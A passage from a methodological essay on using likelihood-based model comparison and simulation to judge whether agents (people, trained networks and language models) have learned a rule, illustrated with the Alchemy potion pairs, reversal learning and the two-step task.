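Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017), in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling*, show how much the two can differ. They simulated a learner that chose between two symbols, one rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and swapped these rates after 15 rounds. They fitted two simple models to its choices. The first repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability and ignores rewards. The second tends to repeat a choice that was rewarded and to switch after one that wasn't.

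The model that ignores rewards had the higher likelihood. The learner usually repeated its last choice, so predicting a repeat was usually right. When the learner did change symbols, the model received the new choice and predicted that the learner would repeat it. But when Palminteri and colleagues had the model make its own choices, its choices could not adapt to the swap, whereas the other model's could. Wilson and Collins conclude that a researcher should discard the model that ignores rewards despite its better fit. They add that the other model's worse fit suggests that it also lacks something important.

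Palminteri and colleagues argue that researchers should reject a model that can't reproduce the behaviour it is supposed to explain, however well it does against its rivals. Such a rejection lasts, whereas a winning model may later lose to a better one. They surveyed about 300 studies, mostly of learning and decision-making, and found that up to 82% of those using computational models reported no simulations.

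Simulation can also show that a fitted model performs a task better than the agent it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins describe a task with three pictures, each of which indicates which of three buttons gives a reward. They simulated a "blind" agent that couldn't see the pictures and another agent that could. The blind agent chose less randomly, so a model that uses the pictures gave higher probabilities to its choices than to those of the other agent, which worked like the model. But when the model was simulated with the parameter values fitted to the blind agent, it learned the task much better than that agent had. A model's likelihoods for different agents are therefore a poor guide to which agent it describes better.

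For the potion test, the researcher should check a pattern that depends on the pairs and that the uninformed model can't produce just by changing β. How often the agent uses green rather than yellow meets both requirements if the researcher looks at cases where red has just lowered a stone from +15 to +1 and cases where red has just raised a stone to +15. The table shows how often each player picks green when it uses either green or yellow.

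| Player | After red lowered the stone | After red raised the stone |
|---|---|---|
| Informed model, β = 0.1 | 82% | 33% |
| Uninformed model, any β | 50% | 50% |
| Habit of using green after red | 80% | 80% |

In the second situation, the informed model prefers yellow because green is certain to ruin the stone, while yellow has a 50% chance of leaving it unchanged. If the agent's use of green drops from well above half to well below it, the uninformed model can't reproduce the pattern. A sensible agent will rarely dip a +15 stone in anything, so filling the second column may take many episodes. A researcher who can read the agent's probabilities can see which of the two potions it prefers even when it almost always leaves the stone alone.

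The researcher should choose this pattern before looking at the results. In Prystawski and colleagues' system, an AI agent proposes eight statistics on which the best model might differ from people, and passes along those that differ significantly at the 5% level. This is a good way to find ideas for better models, but it would be too harsh as a test of one model, because even a perfect model would fail at least one of eight independent checks about a third of the time.

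### How much weight simulation deserves

Palminteri and colleagues don't require a simulated pattern in every study. Sometimes researchers have a question before anyone has found a clear pattern, such as whether people learn more from good news than from bad. In such cases, Palminteri and colleagues accept successful model recovery and accurate prediction of new data as sufficient. Another of their examples shows why reproducing a single pattern may not be enough. A standard reward-learning model reproduced the response to the swap but fitted worse than a model based only on past choices, because the reward-learning model didn't reproduce how each choice depended on the ones before it.

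*Model comparison, not model falsification* (2018) addresses a different debate, although its title sounds like a reply. It argues that we learn more by systematically comparing models with different components than by asking whether people behave optimally. This supports the design of the potion test, where the two models differ in one component, and doesn't conflict with simulating them.

Neither model in the potion test has to be a complete theory of the agent, because we use them to test whether it has learned the pairs. If the informed model fits the agent's choices better but its simulated play puts stones in the cauldron at the wrong time, that flaw may not affect what we learn about the pairs. But if it can't reproduce the agent's use of green and yellow, its better fit probably comes from something other than the pairs. Simulation is most useful here for finding out which behaviour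 produced the better fit, and the likelihood is most useful for measuring how strong the evidence is.

If the baseline agent learned the effect of each colour separately, the fitted uninformed model should also reproduce the agent's steady use of potions across trials. If the model instead used fewer potions as it learned, that would count against this explanation.

### A model that imitates knowledge of the rule

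The last check adds a third model that doesn't use the pairs but can produce choices that look as if it does, much as fixed responses can look like planning in the two-step task. An obvious candidate is the green-after-red habit, whose one parameter is the probability of picking green rather than yellow after red.

Suppose two agents each make 100 choices between green and yellow, half after red has lowered a stone and half after red has raised one. The first agent chooses as the informed model does at β = 0.1, and the second follows the habit. The table gives the log-likelihoods when both agents' choices match the expected proportions exactly and each model has its best parameter value.

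| Agent that made the choices | Informed model | Uninformed model | Habit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the pairs | −55.5 | −69.3 | −68.2 |
| Follows the habit | −67.2 | −69.3 | −50.0 |

With only the first two models, the habit agent would still look slightly informed, by 2.1 log units, even though half the choices come from situations where the habit is a mistake. This is because, in the informed model, the potions differ by 15 points after red has lowered the stone but by only 7 after red has raised it, so the model makes its strongest predictions where the habit happens to agree with it. Adding the habit model corrects the result, since it leads the informed model by 17 log units for this agent. The comparison still correctly identifies the agent that knows the pairs, for which the informed model leads the habit model by almost 13 log units.

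Adding the third model doesn't help if the record contains only choices made after red has lowered a stone. The informed model and the habit model can then both match any preference for green, so they fit the choices equally well. The researcher has to include situations where the rule and the habit that imitates it lead to different actions.

### Common symptoms and what to do about them

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
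|---|---|---|
| The informed model often loses on its own simulated records | Too few diagnostic choices, or a low β | Collect more diagnostic choices, and report how often each verdict would be right |
| AIC and BIC pick different winners | The lead is small compared with the penalties | Collect more choices, or use the measure that did better in model recovery |
| A planner that knows the pairs looks uninformed | The models don't look far enough ahead | Search two or three steps ahead, or leave out situations that need longer plans |
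| The fitted β is close to zero in both models | The models value actions wrongly, or the agent ignores their value | Test the values on choices where both models agree |
| Both models are far below the ceiling | Both leave out something that affects many choices | Replace one part at a time with a flexible network, then add the missing part to both models |
| The winning model can't reproduce the chosen pattern | Its lead comes from some other behaviour | Find the choices that produce the lead, and revise both models |
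| The fitted model plays much better than the agent | The model uses information that the agent doesn't | Add a model without that information |
| A habit model fits as well as the informed model | The rule and the habit recommend the same actions in this record | Add situations where they recommend different actions |

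## What the method has found in people, networks and language models

Psychologists were comparing informed and uninformed models of people's choices long before the potion game. The human task most like the potion pairs is reversal learning, in which one of two options is good and the other is bad. A player who knows this can learn about both options by trying one.

### Two pictures that trade places

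*The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Abstract State-Based Inference* (Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty, 2006) compared models of the choices of 16 people, who each played about 104 rounds in a brain scanner. Each round, the player picked one of two abstract pictures. The good picture won 25 cents 70% of the time and lost 25 cents otherwise, for an average gain of 10 cents. The bad picture won only 40% of the time, for an average loss of 5 cents. Once a player had picked the good picture four times in a row, the pictures swapped odds with a probability of 25% on each further round. The players knew that swaps would come at random times, but not what triggered them.

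The uninformed model is a simple learner. It keeps an estimate of what each picture pays, and after each round it moves the estimate for the chosen picture part of the way towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The estimate for the other picture stays the same. The informed model estimates which picture is currently good, so a bad outcome from one picture raises its estimate for the other.

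Suppose a player is 80% sure that picture A is good and then loses on it three times in a row. A loss is twice as likely from the bad picture as from the good one, so each loss halves the odds on A, from 4 to 1 down to 1 to 2. (This ignores the small chance of a swap.) In the informed model, the probability that B is good is now two-thirds, so the value of B is 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 5 = 5 cents and the value of A is 0. The simple learner's estimate for A has also fallen, but its estimate for B has not changed since the player last gave up on B, usually after losing money. The two models therefore differ most just after a player switches pictures.

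Hampton and colleagues tried several simple learners. The informed model fitted the players' choices better than the best of these (p < 10⁻⁷), and it kept its lead under BIC, which penalised it for having five parameters instead of three. It correctly predicted 92% of the players' decisions to switch or stay, but a model that always predicted "stay" would have been right about 79% of the time, because players switched only about 22 times each. To keep the many stays from outweighing the few switches, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities separately for stays and switches and weighted the two averages equally.

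They also tested an informed model that used the exact rule for swaps, including that no swap could come until the player had made four good choices in a row. It fitted slightly worse than the model that assumed a constant chance of a swap, with a log-likelihood of −0.40 against −0.29 on their measure. We would expect this, because the players had no way to know the exact rule. An informed model should include the regularity under test, but it can fit worse if it also uses information that the player doesn't have.

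This comparison isolates the regularity less well than the one between the two potion models. The informed model includes the rule that exactly one picture is good, but it also allows for swaps and learns by Bayes' rule rather than with a fixed learning rate. Any of these could have contributed to its better fit. A closer match would be the simple learner with only an added update for the picture that the player didn't choose. Hampton's PhD thesis shows that the informed model can be written in roughly this form, with one equation that updates the values of all the options at once. Later work on reversal learning, such as *Anodal tDCS over the medial prefrontal cortex enhances behavioral adaptation after punishments*, treats the update for the unchosen option as an extension of the simple learner.

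### Learning about one picture from another

Baram, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Entorhinal and ventromedial prefrontal cortices abstract and generalize the structure*, used two models that differ in this way. Their game has three pictures, which appear one at a time. Each picture hides a good or bad card, and the player either accepts the picture, betting that the card is good, or rejects it and makes no bet. The chance of a good card is 90% or 10% and switches occasionally. In half of the blocks, pictures A and B always have the same chance of a good card. In the other half they have opposite chances, so a good card behind A suggests a bad one behind B. Picture C is independent of both. The player can tell which kind of block it is from the background colour.

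Both models give each picture a score g between −1 and +1. After a result y, which is +1 for a good card and −1 for a bad one, they update the score of the picture just shown:

g(shown) becomes (1 − α) × g(shown) + α × y

The informed model also updates each of the other two pictures:

g(other) becomes (1 − α|H|) × g(other) + α × H × y

α is the learning rate, and H measures how much the player applies what it learns about one picture to the other. If H is +1, the player treats them as the same picture. If H is −1, it treats them as opposites, and if H is 0, it learns nothing about one from the other. Setting every H to zero turns the informed model into the uninformed one.

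For example, suppose A and B are opposites in a block, α is 0.4, the inverse temperature β is 3 and all scores start at zero. If A turns up a good card, its score rises to 0.4. With H at −1, the informed model also lowers B's score to −0.4 and gives rejecting B a probability of 0.77, while the uninformed model still gives it 0.5. If the player then rejects B, that choice favours the informed model by a factor of 1.5.

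Baram and colleagues fitted both models to 28 people. Because the informed model has five parameters and the uninformed one has two, they gave the informed model a harder test. They fitted it on blocks with one set of pictures and tested it on blocks with the same relationship but different pictures, whereas they fitted and tested the uninformed model on the same choices. The informed model still predicted better (t(27) = 4.29, p = 0.0002). Its average lead was about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the lead across people. When the two models predicted different choices, people tended to choose as the informed model predicted.

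When the researchers fitted the informed model on blocks where A and B matched and tested it on blocks where they were opposites, or the other way round, its predictions became much worse. People had therefore used the right connection in each kind of block, rather than just learning that the pictures were connected. This check is worth copying because a habit such as "after a good card, accept the next picture" would give the same choices in both kinds of block.

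However, the 28 people were selected partly for knowing the correlation. Baram and colleagues trained 49 volunteers over four days, then dropped 17 who either didn't meet the demands of the task or didn't show enough knowledge of the correlation, which the researchers judged from the fitted values of H. A good fit for the informed model is less surprising among people who had already passed a test based on the same model. The result shows that the comparison detects the rule in people who use it, but not how many people would learn it.

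The players in both studies also didn't have to discover the rule from rewards alone. Baram and colleagues told people at the start of each training block that two of the pictures were correlated, but not which two or in which direction. Hampton and colleagues trained their players on simpler versions of the game before the scan, and Hampton says in his thesis that the work isn't a study of learning. An artificial agent in Alchemy gets no such instructions and has to find the pairs during training, so a failure to use them is less surprising than it would be in a person who had been told.

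### Two strategies in one player

Hampton and colleagues also point out that their method assumes a single learning system controls a person's choices. Researchers designed the two-step task to look for two systems at once, planning and habit. In this task, option A usually leads to room 1 and option B to room 2. On 30% of rounds, the chosen option leads to its less usual room, which is called a rare transition.

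The habitual player gives credit for a reward to the option it picked at the start. The planner gives the credit to the room, and values each option by the rooms it may lead to:

V(A) = 0.7 × V(room 1) + 0.3 × V(room 2)

V(B) = 0.3 × V(room 1) + 0.7 × V(room 2)

A room is worth as much as the better option inside it. Suppose both rooms are worth 0.5, the learning rate is 0.4 and β is 5. The player picks A, lands in room 2 and gets a reward, which raises the value of room 2 to 0.7. For the planner, A is now worth 0.56 and B is worth 0.64, so it repeats A 40% of the time. The habitual player raises the value of A itself from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves B at 0.5, so it repeats A 73% of the time.

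The table gives the chance of repeating A after each kind of round when the other option in each room is worth 0.3. A round without a reward therefore lowers the value of the room to 0.3. The last column is for a player who averages the planner's and the habitual player's values before choosing.

| Last round | Habitual player | Planner | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | 73% | 60% | 67% |
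| Rare transition, reward | 73% | 40% | 57% |
| Usual room, no reward | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 27% | 60% | 43% |

The habitual player's choices depend only on the reward, while the planner's depend on the combination of reward and route. Daw and colleagues introduced the task in 2011 and found both effects in people, a pattern like that in the last column. Their hybrid model, which gives a person's planning a weight between 0 and 1, became a standard way to measure how much someone plans.

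The hybrid model's advantage can be small compared with what it leaves unexplained. Kwon and colleagues had a language model write and improve models of the choices of 548 people, who each played 200 rounds. They scored every model on people whose data were not used in the search. The average BIC, for which lower is better, was 257.9 for a habitual model and 255.2 for a hybrid one. Models that the search developed starting from either one averaged about 221. Adding planning to the habitual model therefore improved the score by 2.7 points, while the search improved on the hybrid by about 34.

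That makes the hybrid model's small lead less secure, though it doesn't show that people don't plan, since the new models may contain planning too. The same search also found models that beat a simple learner in a reversal task with three options, where 386 people had played 90 rounds each. The most successful version of the search lowered the average BIC from 76.1 to 70.6.

### Habitual players who look like planners

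Many studies of the two-step task count how often people repeat a choice after each kind of round, as in the table, instead of comparing likelihoods. They treat the combined effect of reward and route as a sign of planning. Akam and colleagues showed that this shortcut can mistake a habitual player for a planner, even when the player knows nothing about the routes.

The failure appeared in their simplified version of the task, which has one option per room. Each option leads to its usual room 80% of the time. At any moment, one room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. The correct option is the one that usually leads to the better room. Choosing it wins 68% of the time, and choosing the other wins 32%. The habitual player in their simulations won 59.4% of rounds at its best settings, so it must have chosen correctly about 76% of the time.

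The player's choice was correct in 93% of the rounds where it reached the usual room and got a reward, but in only 44% of the rounds where the reward followed a rare transition. In those rounds, the reward probably came from the better room, and the player had picked the option that usually leads to the other one. A habitual player tends to choose correctly when past rewards have already given the correct option a high value, and that high value also makes it likely to pick the option again. It therefore repeats its choice more often after a reward in the usual room than after a reward that followed a rare transition, which looks like planning.

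Akam and colleagues confirmed that a correction suggested in earlier work removes the false sign of planning. The correction adds a term to the statistical analysis for the tendency to repeat correct choices. In a version of the simplified task with drifting payouts, the term also had to reflect how much better one room was than the other. Comparing likelihoods avoids this error without a special term, because each model's values carry over from round to round. The original task is much less affected, because its routes and rewards are too random for the player's values to differ much.

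A likelihood comparison can still favour the wrong model if the right one isn't included. Akam and colleagues built two players that never work out where an option will lead. One follows fixed responses to the last round, such as choosing A after a reward in room 1. In the simplified task, each result points to the better room 80% of the time, so if we ignore the occasional swap, this player chooses correctly on 80% of rounds and wins about 61% of all rounds, slightly more than the habitual player.

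The other player tracks the probability that each room is currently the better one, updating it by Bayes' rule after every round. It then chooses A if room 1 is probably better and B if room 2 is. Akam and colleagues call this the latent-state agent because which room is better is a hidden, or latent, state. At its best settings, it won about as often as the planner.

The player with fixed responses is fairly easy to identify because its choice depends only on the round just before, whereas older rounds also influence a planner's choices, with an effect that fades gradually. The latent-state agent shows the same gradual fading, so Akam and colleagues could tell it apart from the planner only by likelihood. They simulated five kinds of player on both versions of the task, fitted all five models to each, and found that every player's choices were most probable under its own model.

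The planner model also fitted the latent-state agent's choices better than either habitual model did. A researcher who compared only these models would therefore conclude that the agent plans.

How serious the mistake is depends on the question. The latent-state agent doesn't look ahead, but its choices do fit the way the routes work, because its fixed link between "room 1 is better" and "choose A" is right only while A usually leads to room 1. Its behaviour therefore reflects that regularity, but it wouldn't adapt if someone changed the routes, at least until it had learned new links. The potion test has the same ambiguity, because an agent with a separate learned response for every combination of colour and result would look informed without having any general idea of opposites.

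### Planners who look like creatures of habit

The opposite mistake is also possible. In 2020, Feher da Silva and Hare argued that a player who only plans can look partly habitual if it misunderstands the task. They also reported that more detailed instructions led people to choose mostly as planners do, with little sign of habit.

A variation on the earlier example shows how this happens. Suppose a player overreacts to its latest trip and believes that A will lead to the same room as last time on 90% of rounds. It hasn't used B recently and still thinks, correctly, that B leads to room 2 on 70% of rounds. After picking A, landing in room 2 and getting a reward, the player values A at 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68 and B at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. It repeats A 55% of the time, while a planner that knew the true probabilities would repeat it 40% of the time.

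Its chances of repeating A in the four rows of the table are 65%, 55%, 35% and 45%. The equal mixture of planning and habit gives 67%, 57%, 33% and 43%. Telling these two players apart by these percentages would take a long record, even though the first has no habits. Akam and colleagues found the same tendency when they simulated a planner that kept revising its estimates of the routes. The more weight it gave to the latest trip, the weaker the usual sign of planning became and the more its choices depended on the reward alone.

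The argument's weakness is that a planner with a suitable mistaken belief could produce almost any pattern of choices. A researcher can make the argument testable by writing down a particular mistaken belief as a third model and comparing it with the mixture over a whole record, where choices also depend on older trips. Changing the instructions is another test, because a better explanation of the task should correct a mistaken belief more easily than it would change a habit.

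In the potion test, this kind of error would hide knowledge of the pairs. Suppose an agent knows that red and green are opposites but misremembers the red potion as having improved the stone. The agent will avoid green when it should use it, and the uninformed model will fit its choices better. A researcher can check for this by seeing whether the agent uses red sensibly later in the episode. If it doesn't, the problem may be its memory rather than its knowledge of the pairs.

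### Trained networks

In work published in 2016 and 2018, Jane Wang, the first author of the *Alchemy* paper, and her colleagues used meta-reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on families of related reward tasks, then froze the networks' weights. On the two-step task, the frozen networks tended to switch options after a reward that followed a rare transition, as a planner does. This was striking because the training method was habitual, meaning that it only strengthens actions that led to reward.

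The latent-state agent would switch in the same situation, so this pattern alone can't show that a network looks ahead. A network is also likely to learn such a shortcut. Akam and colleagues expected animals with a lot of practice to be the ones that discover it, since they see enough rounds to notice where rewards tend to come from next. A network usually has far more practice than any animal.

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found that a small three-layer transformer used neither of the two standard strategies. The network receives a record of another agent's exploration of a new maze, then has to choose moves towards a reward from a given starting place. It was trained to predict the best move in many mazes, then tested, with its weights fixed, on places that looked different from any it had seen.

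The mazes in one family were grids of 25 squares. After the record had shown the reward once, the network's performance was close to the maximum. The network also took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves. These shortcuts often went through squares that didn't appear in the record.

The other family consisted of branching mazes, each with an entrance at the root of a tree and a reward somewhere among the branches. Here Fang and Rajan compared the network with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each move from rewards. They gave the Q-learner the same record and trained it until it stopped improving. When the test began at a place that appeared in the record before the reward, the two did about equally well. When the starting place appeared only after the last reward, the Q-learner did worse.

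The difference arises because Q-learning passes value backwards along the recorded moves, so a place that the explorer reached only while walking away from the reward gets no value. Fang and Rajan concluded that the network had learned to infer how to undo a move. This regularity is much like the potion pairs, because a player who has seen a step from X to Y can work out the step from Y to X without trying it. Dividing the tests by starting place had the same effect as picking out diagnostic choices.

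Success from those places isn't conclusive, though. The best move is a left or right turn into a branch at only six of the test maze's 127 places. Almost everywhere else the best move is back towards the entrance, and the network strongly tended to make that move. Going back by default would help it from most starting places even if it couldn't undo a single move. This default also limits what a comparison of choices could show, because a careful planner and a player that always heads back would make the same move at about 94% of the places.

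Fang and Rajan's main evidence therefore came from inside the network. In the branching mazes, they think the network marks the moves in its memory that lie on the path between the entrance and the reward, then checks whether its current place is on that path. If so, it takes the correct turn, and if not, it heads back. In the grids, it seems to arrange the squares into a map, work out the direction from its current square to the reward and move that way. Neither method stores a reliable value for every place, as a habitual learner would, or traces a route step by step, as a planner would.

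Comparing only a planner with a Q-learner would have missed this. The shortcuts, for instance, would have counted in favour of the planner, although the network doesn't trace routes. The finding is limited because Fang and Rajan analysed only the best of five trained networks in detail, and they accept that other training tasks may produce more ordinary planners. Their network also learned from examples of the best move, whereas the agents in Alchemy learned from rewards.

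### Language models

Researchers have given the same tasks to language models by describing each round in words. Binz and Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, showed signs of planning on the two-step task. In 2024, CogBench extended this testing to 35 language models, using seven psychology experiments. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so these results are more useful for learning how to run such tests than for judging what current systems can do.

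Hayes and colleagues, also in 2024, came closer to the method here by fitting complete learning models to four language models' choices between slot machines. They found a preference for the first machine in the prompt, which would be a serious problem in a two-step task. If the prompt always listed option A first, this preference would make the language model repeat A more often after every kind of round, and a researcher whose fitted model left it out could mistake it for a habit. Shuffling the options and fitting a term for position, as Hayes and colleagues did, would help.

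Unlike a network trained only on one game, a language model may have read descriptions of the well-known two-step task, including the usual probabilities and how a planner should respond. Its choices could then fit the informed model from the first round, before it had learned the routes from experience. Renaming the rooms and options would help disguise the task, but the language model might still recognize it from the 70 to 30 split.

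A stronger check would adapt Baram and colleagues' design. A researcher could write half of the games so that two options always have the same chance of a reward, and the other half so that they have opposite chances, without telling the language model which kind it is playing. A model that relies on a remembered rule would apply the same relationship in both kinds of game. If the model instead learns from the results, H should start near zero in each game, then move towards +1 in one kind and −1 in the other. The researcher can track this by fitting H separately to the early and late rounds, pooling many games of each kind to get enough choices for a reliable estimate.

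## What a better fit shows about an agent's understanding, and which tests can add to it

If the informed model predicts an agent's choices better than the uninformed model does, it is tempting to say that the agent understands the rule. For the potion pairs in Alchemy, getting from the result to that claim takes three further steps:

1. The informed model fits the agent's choices better.
2. So the agent's choices depend on the pairs.
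3. So something inside the agent represents the pairs.
4. So the agent learned the pairs in training and understands them.

Each "so" can be wrong, and each needs its own kind of experiment.

| Step | How it can go wrong | Experiments that help |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | The agent follows a habit or pattern that usually agrees with the rule | Use a matched game without the rule, or count mistakes that the rule would prevent |
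| From 2 to 3 | The rule is in the agent's input, or the agent has many separate responses | Read and alter the network's internal activity, or give the agent new goals |
| From 3 to 4 | The rule came from somewhere other than training, or the agent can use it only in familiar ways | Test copies saved during training, or pose the problem in an unfamiliar form |

The inference can also fail in the other direction, because an agent that knows the pairs may still choose as if it didn't.

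### A matched game without the rule

A rule produces statistical patterns, and an agent can learn the patterns without learning the rule. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, built two versions of a game to distinguish the two kinds of learning. The player sees a 7 × 7 grid of white tiles with one red tile showing. Clicking a white tile turns it red or blue, and the player tries to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. In the first version, a short set of rules generates the boards, so the red tiles always form a chain, a tree or a loop.

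The control boards are meant to keep the statistics of the rule-based boards without following their rules. Kumar and colleagues trained a small network to predict the colour of any tile on a rule-based board from the other 48, with about 99% accuracy. To make a control board, they coloured the tiles at random, then hid each tile in turn and picked its new colour using the probabilities the network gave. They went through the whole grid 20 times. The finished boards did not differ significantly from the rule-based ones in the balance of red and blue, in how often neighbouring tiles matched, or in a similar measure for groups of three tiles.

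Researchers trained recurrent networks for a million episodes on either rule-based boards or control boards. They also recruited 25 untrained people for each kind of board. People did better on the rule-based boards, where they uncovered fewer blue tiles, while the networks did better on the control boards. People outperformed the networks on both kinds.

If the control boards had simply been harder, both groups would have done worse on them. The opposite results suggest that people used the rules and the networks relied more on the patterns. People also did better on control boards that obeyed the rules by chance than on the other control boards, which supports the same explanation.

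The evidence about the networks is weaker. A neural network generated the control boards, so they may contain patterns that other networks find easy to learn. The networks could then do better on the control boards even if those trained on the rule-based boards had learned part of the rules. A more direct test would train a network on the rule-based boards and then run it on the control boards. Its performance should drop if it relied on the rules and stay about the same if it relied on statistics that both sets of boards share.

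The result also depends on the rule. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with eight rules, such as symmetry, rectangles and zigzags, each with its own control boards. The overall pattern was the same, and every rule except one that produced crosses helped people more than networks. People did no better on symmetrical boards than on the matching controls, perhaps because the symmetry was hard to notice. This time the networks did better than people on the control boards in seven of the eight cases, although their lead over all eight together was not significant (p = 0.34).

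For the potion pairs, a control game is easy to build and doesn't require a network. The researcher shuffles which colours are opposites at the start of each episode and leaves the rest of Alchemy unchanged. Six colours can be split into three pairs in 15 ways, and each way allows 48 assignments of effects, which gives exactly the 720 lists of the one-to-one prior.

An agent trained on this game can't learn that red and green are opposites, because in most episodes they aren't. That makes it a useful reference agent. It has the same kind of network and the same amount of practice as the agent under test, so it probably shares many of its behavioral tendencies. If the informed model also fit this agent's choices better, the researcher would know that something other than the pairs was responsible.

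The researcher can also change the pairs for an agent trained on the normal game. In the earlier example, red has lowered a stone from +15 to +1. Suppose the player now has one potion of each of the other five colours. In the normal game, a player who knows the pairs picks green and gets a stone worth 15. In a changed game where red's opposite is never green, the same choice gives a stone worth 0 on average. A player who picks any of the five colours at random averages 3 in both games. A large drop in the agent's average after the change therefore shows that it was relying on the link between red and green.

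This test should use only the first few choices of each episode, before the agent can adjust to the new pairs. It also can't rule out the green-after-red habit.

### Mistakes that the rule would prevent

An agent can score well without fully understanding a task. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained an agent that averaged 272.9 points per episode, compared with 284.4 for the ideal observer. It closed 92% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. The researchers then counted how often it made mistakes that a player who knew the rules would avoid.

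The agent can make a mistake about the pairs when it has seen an orange potion turn a small stone into a large one earlier in the episode, but hasn't yet seen what yellow does. A player who knows the pairs can tell that yellow turns large stones small, so it would never waste a yellow potion on a small stone. AlKhamissi and colleagues counted one mistake each time the agent did so. They didn't count potions that had no effect because of a missing edge.

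The ideal observer made no such mistakes. The agent made fewer than the random heuristic but still many, even though it had lost 0.2 points in training for every potion that did nothing. It also often failed to apply another rule of the game, that a colour which makes one stone pointy can't change any stone that is already pointy.

The agent could score well despite these mistakes because knowing the pairs is useful only for a short time. It saves the player from testing a colour, so it stops mattering once the player has seen what both colours in the pair do. An episode contains 120 potions, and a player can test all six colours in the first trial or two. When no edges were missing, the agent scored 309.9 points to the ideal observer's 313.3, a difference of about 1%. The agent fell furthest behind in the first trial, when knowing the pairs is most useful.

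Counting mistakes doesn't require a value for β or any assumptions about how far ahead the agent looks. But it uses only part of the evidence, because it ignores cases where the agent correctly chose green to reverse the effect of red. The number of mistakes also depends on how often the agent tries new colours, so an agent that dips few stones will make few mistakes, whatever it knows.

The rate of wasted potions is more useful than the count. If half the stones are small when the agent first tries yellow, an agent that ignores the pairs will waste about half of those potions, while one that knows the pairs and remembers what orange did will waste none. If the agent wastes 20%, it might know only some of the pairs, or know them all but sometimes forget what it saw. The researcher can distinguish these explanations by calculating the rate for each pair, and for dips made soon after the agent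 saw the opposite colour.

### When the interface gets in the way

AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that the format of an agent's observations and actions can determine whether it learns to use what it has seen. In the original symbolic game, the agent chooses a potion by its position in a list of twelve. Position 2 may hold a pink potion in one trial and an orange one in the next, so the same action can have different effects within an episode. In their version, the agent chooses a colour, and a small program finds a potion of that colour. They also simplified the input to show how many potions of each colour are left.

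The agent has a memory that records what each potion did during the episode. The table shows the agent's score after training with each format, and the same trained agent's score when its memory was left empty.

| Input format | Action format | Score | Score without the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | New | 272.9 | 168.9 |
| Original | New | 243.8 | 171.6 |
| Original | Original | 156.3 | 156.7 |

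With the original action format, the agent scored about the same as Wang and colleagues' agent, and losing its memory made no difference. It had not learned to use the record of what the potions did. An agent that ignores what the red potion did can't use the pairs to work out what the green one will do, so it would probably look uninformed in a model comparison.

That finding would correctly describe the agent's choices, but it wouldn't show that this kind of network can't learn the pairs. The obstacle is an earlier step, connecting a position in the list with a colour. The same obstacle may explain why Wang and colleagues' baseline agent looked uninformed, but their agent had a different design, so its similar score is only suggestive.

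Besides the new formats, the agent had help from penalties during training, which discouraged wasting potions, trying to use a colour that had run out, and using the same colour twice in a row on one stone. Without these penalties, the agent scored 236.1. AlKhamissi and colleagues concluded that poor exploration had been limiting its learning. To test whether a type of agent can learn a rule, researchers should therefore try more than one interface and more than one way of encouraging exploration.

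### Information an agent has but does not use

Language models provide a different example of an agent failing to use the information it has. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) had four language models play a text version of Alchemy. Each model's prompt contained the full history of the current episode, but none of the models had been trained on the game itself. The researchers later extended the work to models released in 2025.

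Google's Gemini 2.5 did best. It scored significantly higher than the random heuristic without any help, as did OpenAI's o4-mini by a smaller margin. None of the four models improved significantly from the first trial to the last five, although the history contained more and more information about the potions. Sawyer and colleagues' explanation for Gemini is that it played well in the first trial and so had less room to improve.

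They then tried two kinds of help. In the first, the prompt explained the rules that hold in every episode, but not what the potions did in the current one. Gemini's average score rose slightly, the other three models' scores rose a lot, and Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet now improved over the episode. In the second, the prompt left out the rules but asked the model to summarise its observations after each trial. All the models except o4-mini improved significantly over the episode.

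The request for a summary added no facts about the game, so its effect shows that the agents already had useful information they weren't using in ordinary play. A summary can help simply by listing what each colour did, so the effect doesn't show that the agents had discovered the pairs. To test whether they had, a researcher could run the model comparison separately on choices made with and without summaries. If the informed model fit better only when the agent wrote summaries, the uninformed model's better fit in ordinary play would reflect a failure to find or use the pairs without that help.

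Sawyer and colleagues also changed the chemistry halfway through a 20-trial game without telling the models. When given summaries and an explanation of the pairs and stone values, Gemini and Claude recovered fully after an initial drop. Without that help, both models' scores collapsed. Each condition had only 10 episodes, so small differences between models could be due to chance. Much stronger models have also appeared since. The design is still useful because it distinguishes having a strategy that works in one situation from being able to build a new one.

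### Evidence from inside the network

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked inside the agent, recording the activity of individual units in its network much as neuroscientists record single brain cells. In the part of the network that reads from memory, 10 of the 64 units (15.6%) had positive activity when the agent chose one colour and negative activity when it chose the opposite colour. One unit, for instance, responded strongly to turquoise and in the opposite direction to pink. No units in the network's other main part, which carries information from step to step, did this.

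This suggests that the network treats paired colours as related, but a unit could also respond in opposite directions to two colours by chance. Only three of the 15 possible combinations of two colours are real pairs, so the other 12 provide a natural comparison. AlKhamissi and colleagues don't report how often units responded in opposite directions to colours that aren't a pair, such as red and yellow.

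They also recorded these units without switching them off. A network can contain a pattern that has no effect on its choices, so recording alone doesn't show that the agent uses these units. If the agent uses them to apply the pairs, holding the units at their average activity should increase the mistakes that the pairs would prevent, and should affect other mistakes much less. They did remove the agent's whole memory, but this shows only that the agent uses past results, not how it uses them.

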